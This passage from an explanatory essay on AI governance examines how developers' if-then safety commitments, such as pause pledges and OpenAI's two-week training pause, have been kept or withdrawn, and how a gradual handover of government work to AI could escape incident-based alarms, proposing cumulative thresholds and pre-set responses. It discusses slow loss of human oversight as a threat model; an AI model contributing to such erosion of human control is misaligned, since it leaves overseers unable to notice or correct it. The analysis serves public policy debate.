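Anthropic's reasoning about competitors may be right, since a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful one in the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Keeping the promise required no sacrifice then, and Anthropic withdrew it as the models approached the level at which it might have had to pause, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent.

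OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even during development. In July 2026, outside experts suggested that OpenAI's models had already reached that level. In August, the company announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached it in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development for safety reasons, so the commitment may have had some effect. But OpenAI decided for itself whether the model had reached the threshold and how long to pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then began rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the thresholds.

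Another kind of commitment depends on what rivals do. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition addresses its objection to pausing alone, but the commitment can't take effect yet because nobody can check what the others are doing. A law could solve both problems by binding every company at once and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact includes independent checks, but negotiations wouldn't take place before 2027.

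### Would a slow loss set off an alarm?

The break-ins happened on known dates and had victims outside the company. The developers admitted what had happened, and investigators had laws to apply. A gradual loss of influence may have none of these features. When a ministry hands over a little more work to AI each year, with the legislature's approval, it breaks no law and has no incident to report. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A welfare office losing its last experienced caseworker doesn't obviously fit this definition.

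*Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this problem "frog boiling", meaning that people get used to each small change and never notice how much has changed overall. The paper leaves job losses and other economic effects for later research. On its checklist, the missing office jobs in the United States would score badly, because they disappeared gradually and it is unclear how much AI is to blame. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that near misses can make people less careful, because each one that ends without disaster makes the next seem normal. For example, an office that gets through three failures of its AI system may conclude that it can survive any failure.

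A scare about a different problem might help prompt action. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, though the disease had nothing to do with the crops. Similarly, an AI failure that delayed a million benefit payments could make voters ask why nobody was left to process the claims by hand. But *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* warns that people could pass a point of no return while happy and unaware of it, and a scare after that would come too late.

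An alarm built for slow changes would be more dependable. The United States has had one for unemployment since 1970. When a state's unemployment rate passes a set level and is at least 20 percent higher than in the previous two years, workers who have used up their ordinary benefits get more weeks of benefits, without a new vote in Congress. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in many states stayed high but stopped rising, so the extra benefits were about to end while people still needed them. In December 2010, Congress let states compare the rate with an earlier year as well.

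An alarm for human influence could fail in the same way. Suppose a government tests every year how many claims its welfare offices can handle without AI, and the alarm goes off if the number falls by at least 10 percent from the year before. If the number falls by 5 percent a year, the offices will lose half their capacity in about 14 years and the alarm will never go off. If the government instead compares each result with the first one, the alarm will go off in the third year.

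The government could also decide in advance how to respond to a warning. In the example of the office whose caseworkers will retire in two years, a law could release the money for new staff as soon as the office failed its drill. Without the eight-month wait for a budget, the office would need 20 months instead of 28, leaving four to spare. A later legislature could repeal the law, as Anthropic withdrew its promise, but it would have to do so openly and explain why the office no longer needed people who could do its work.
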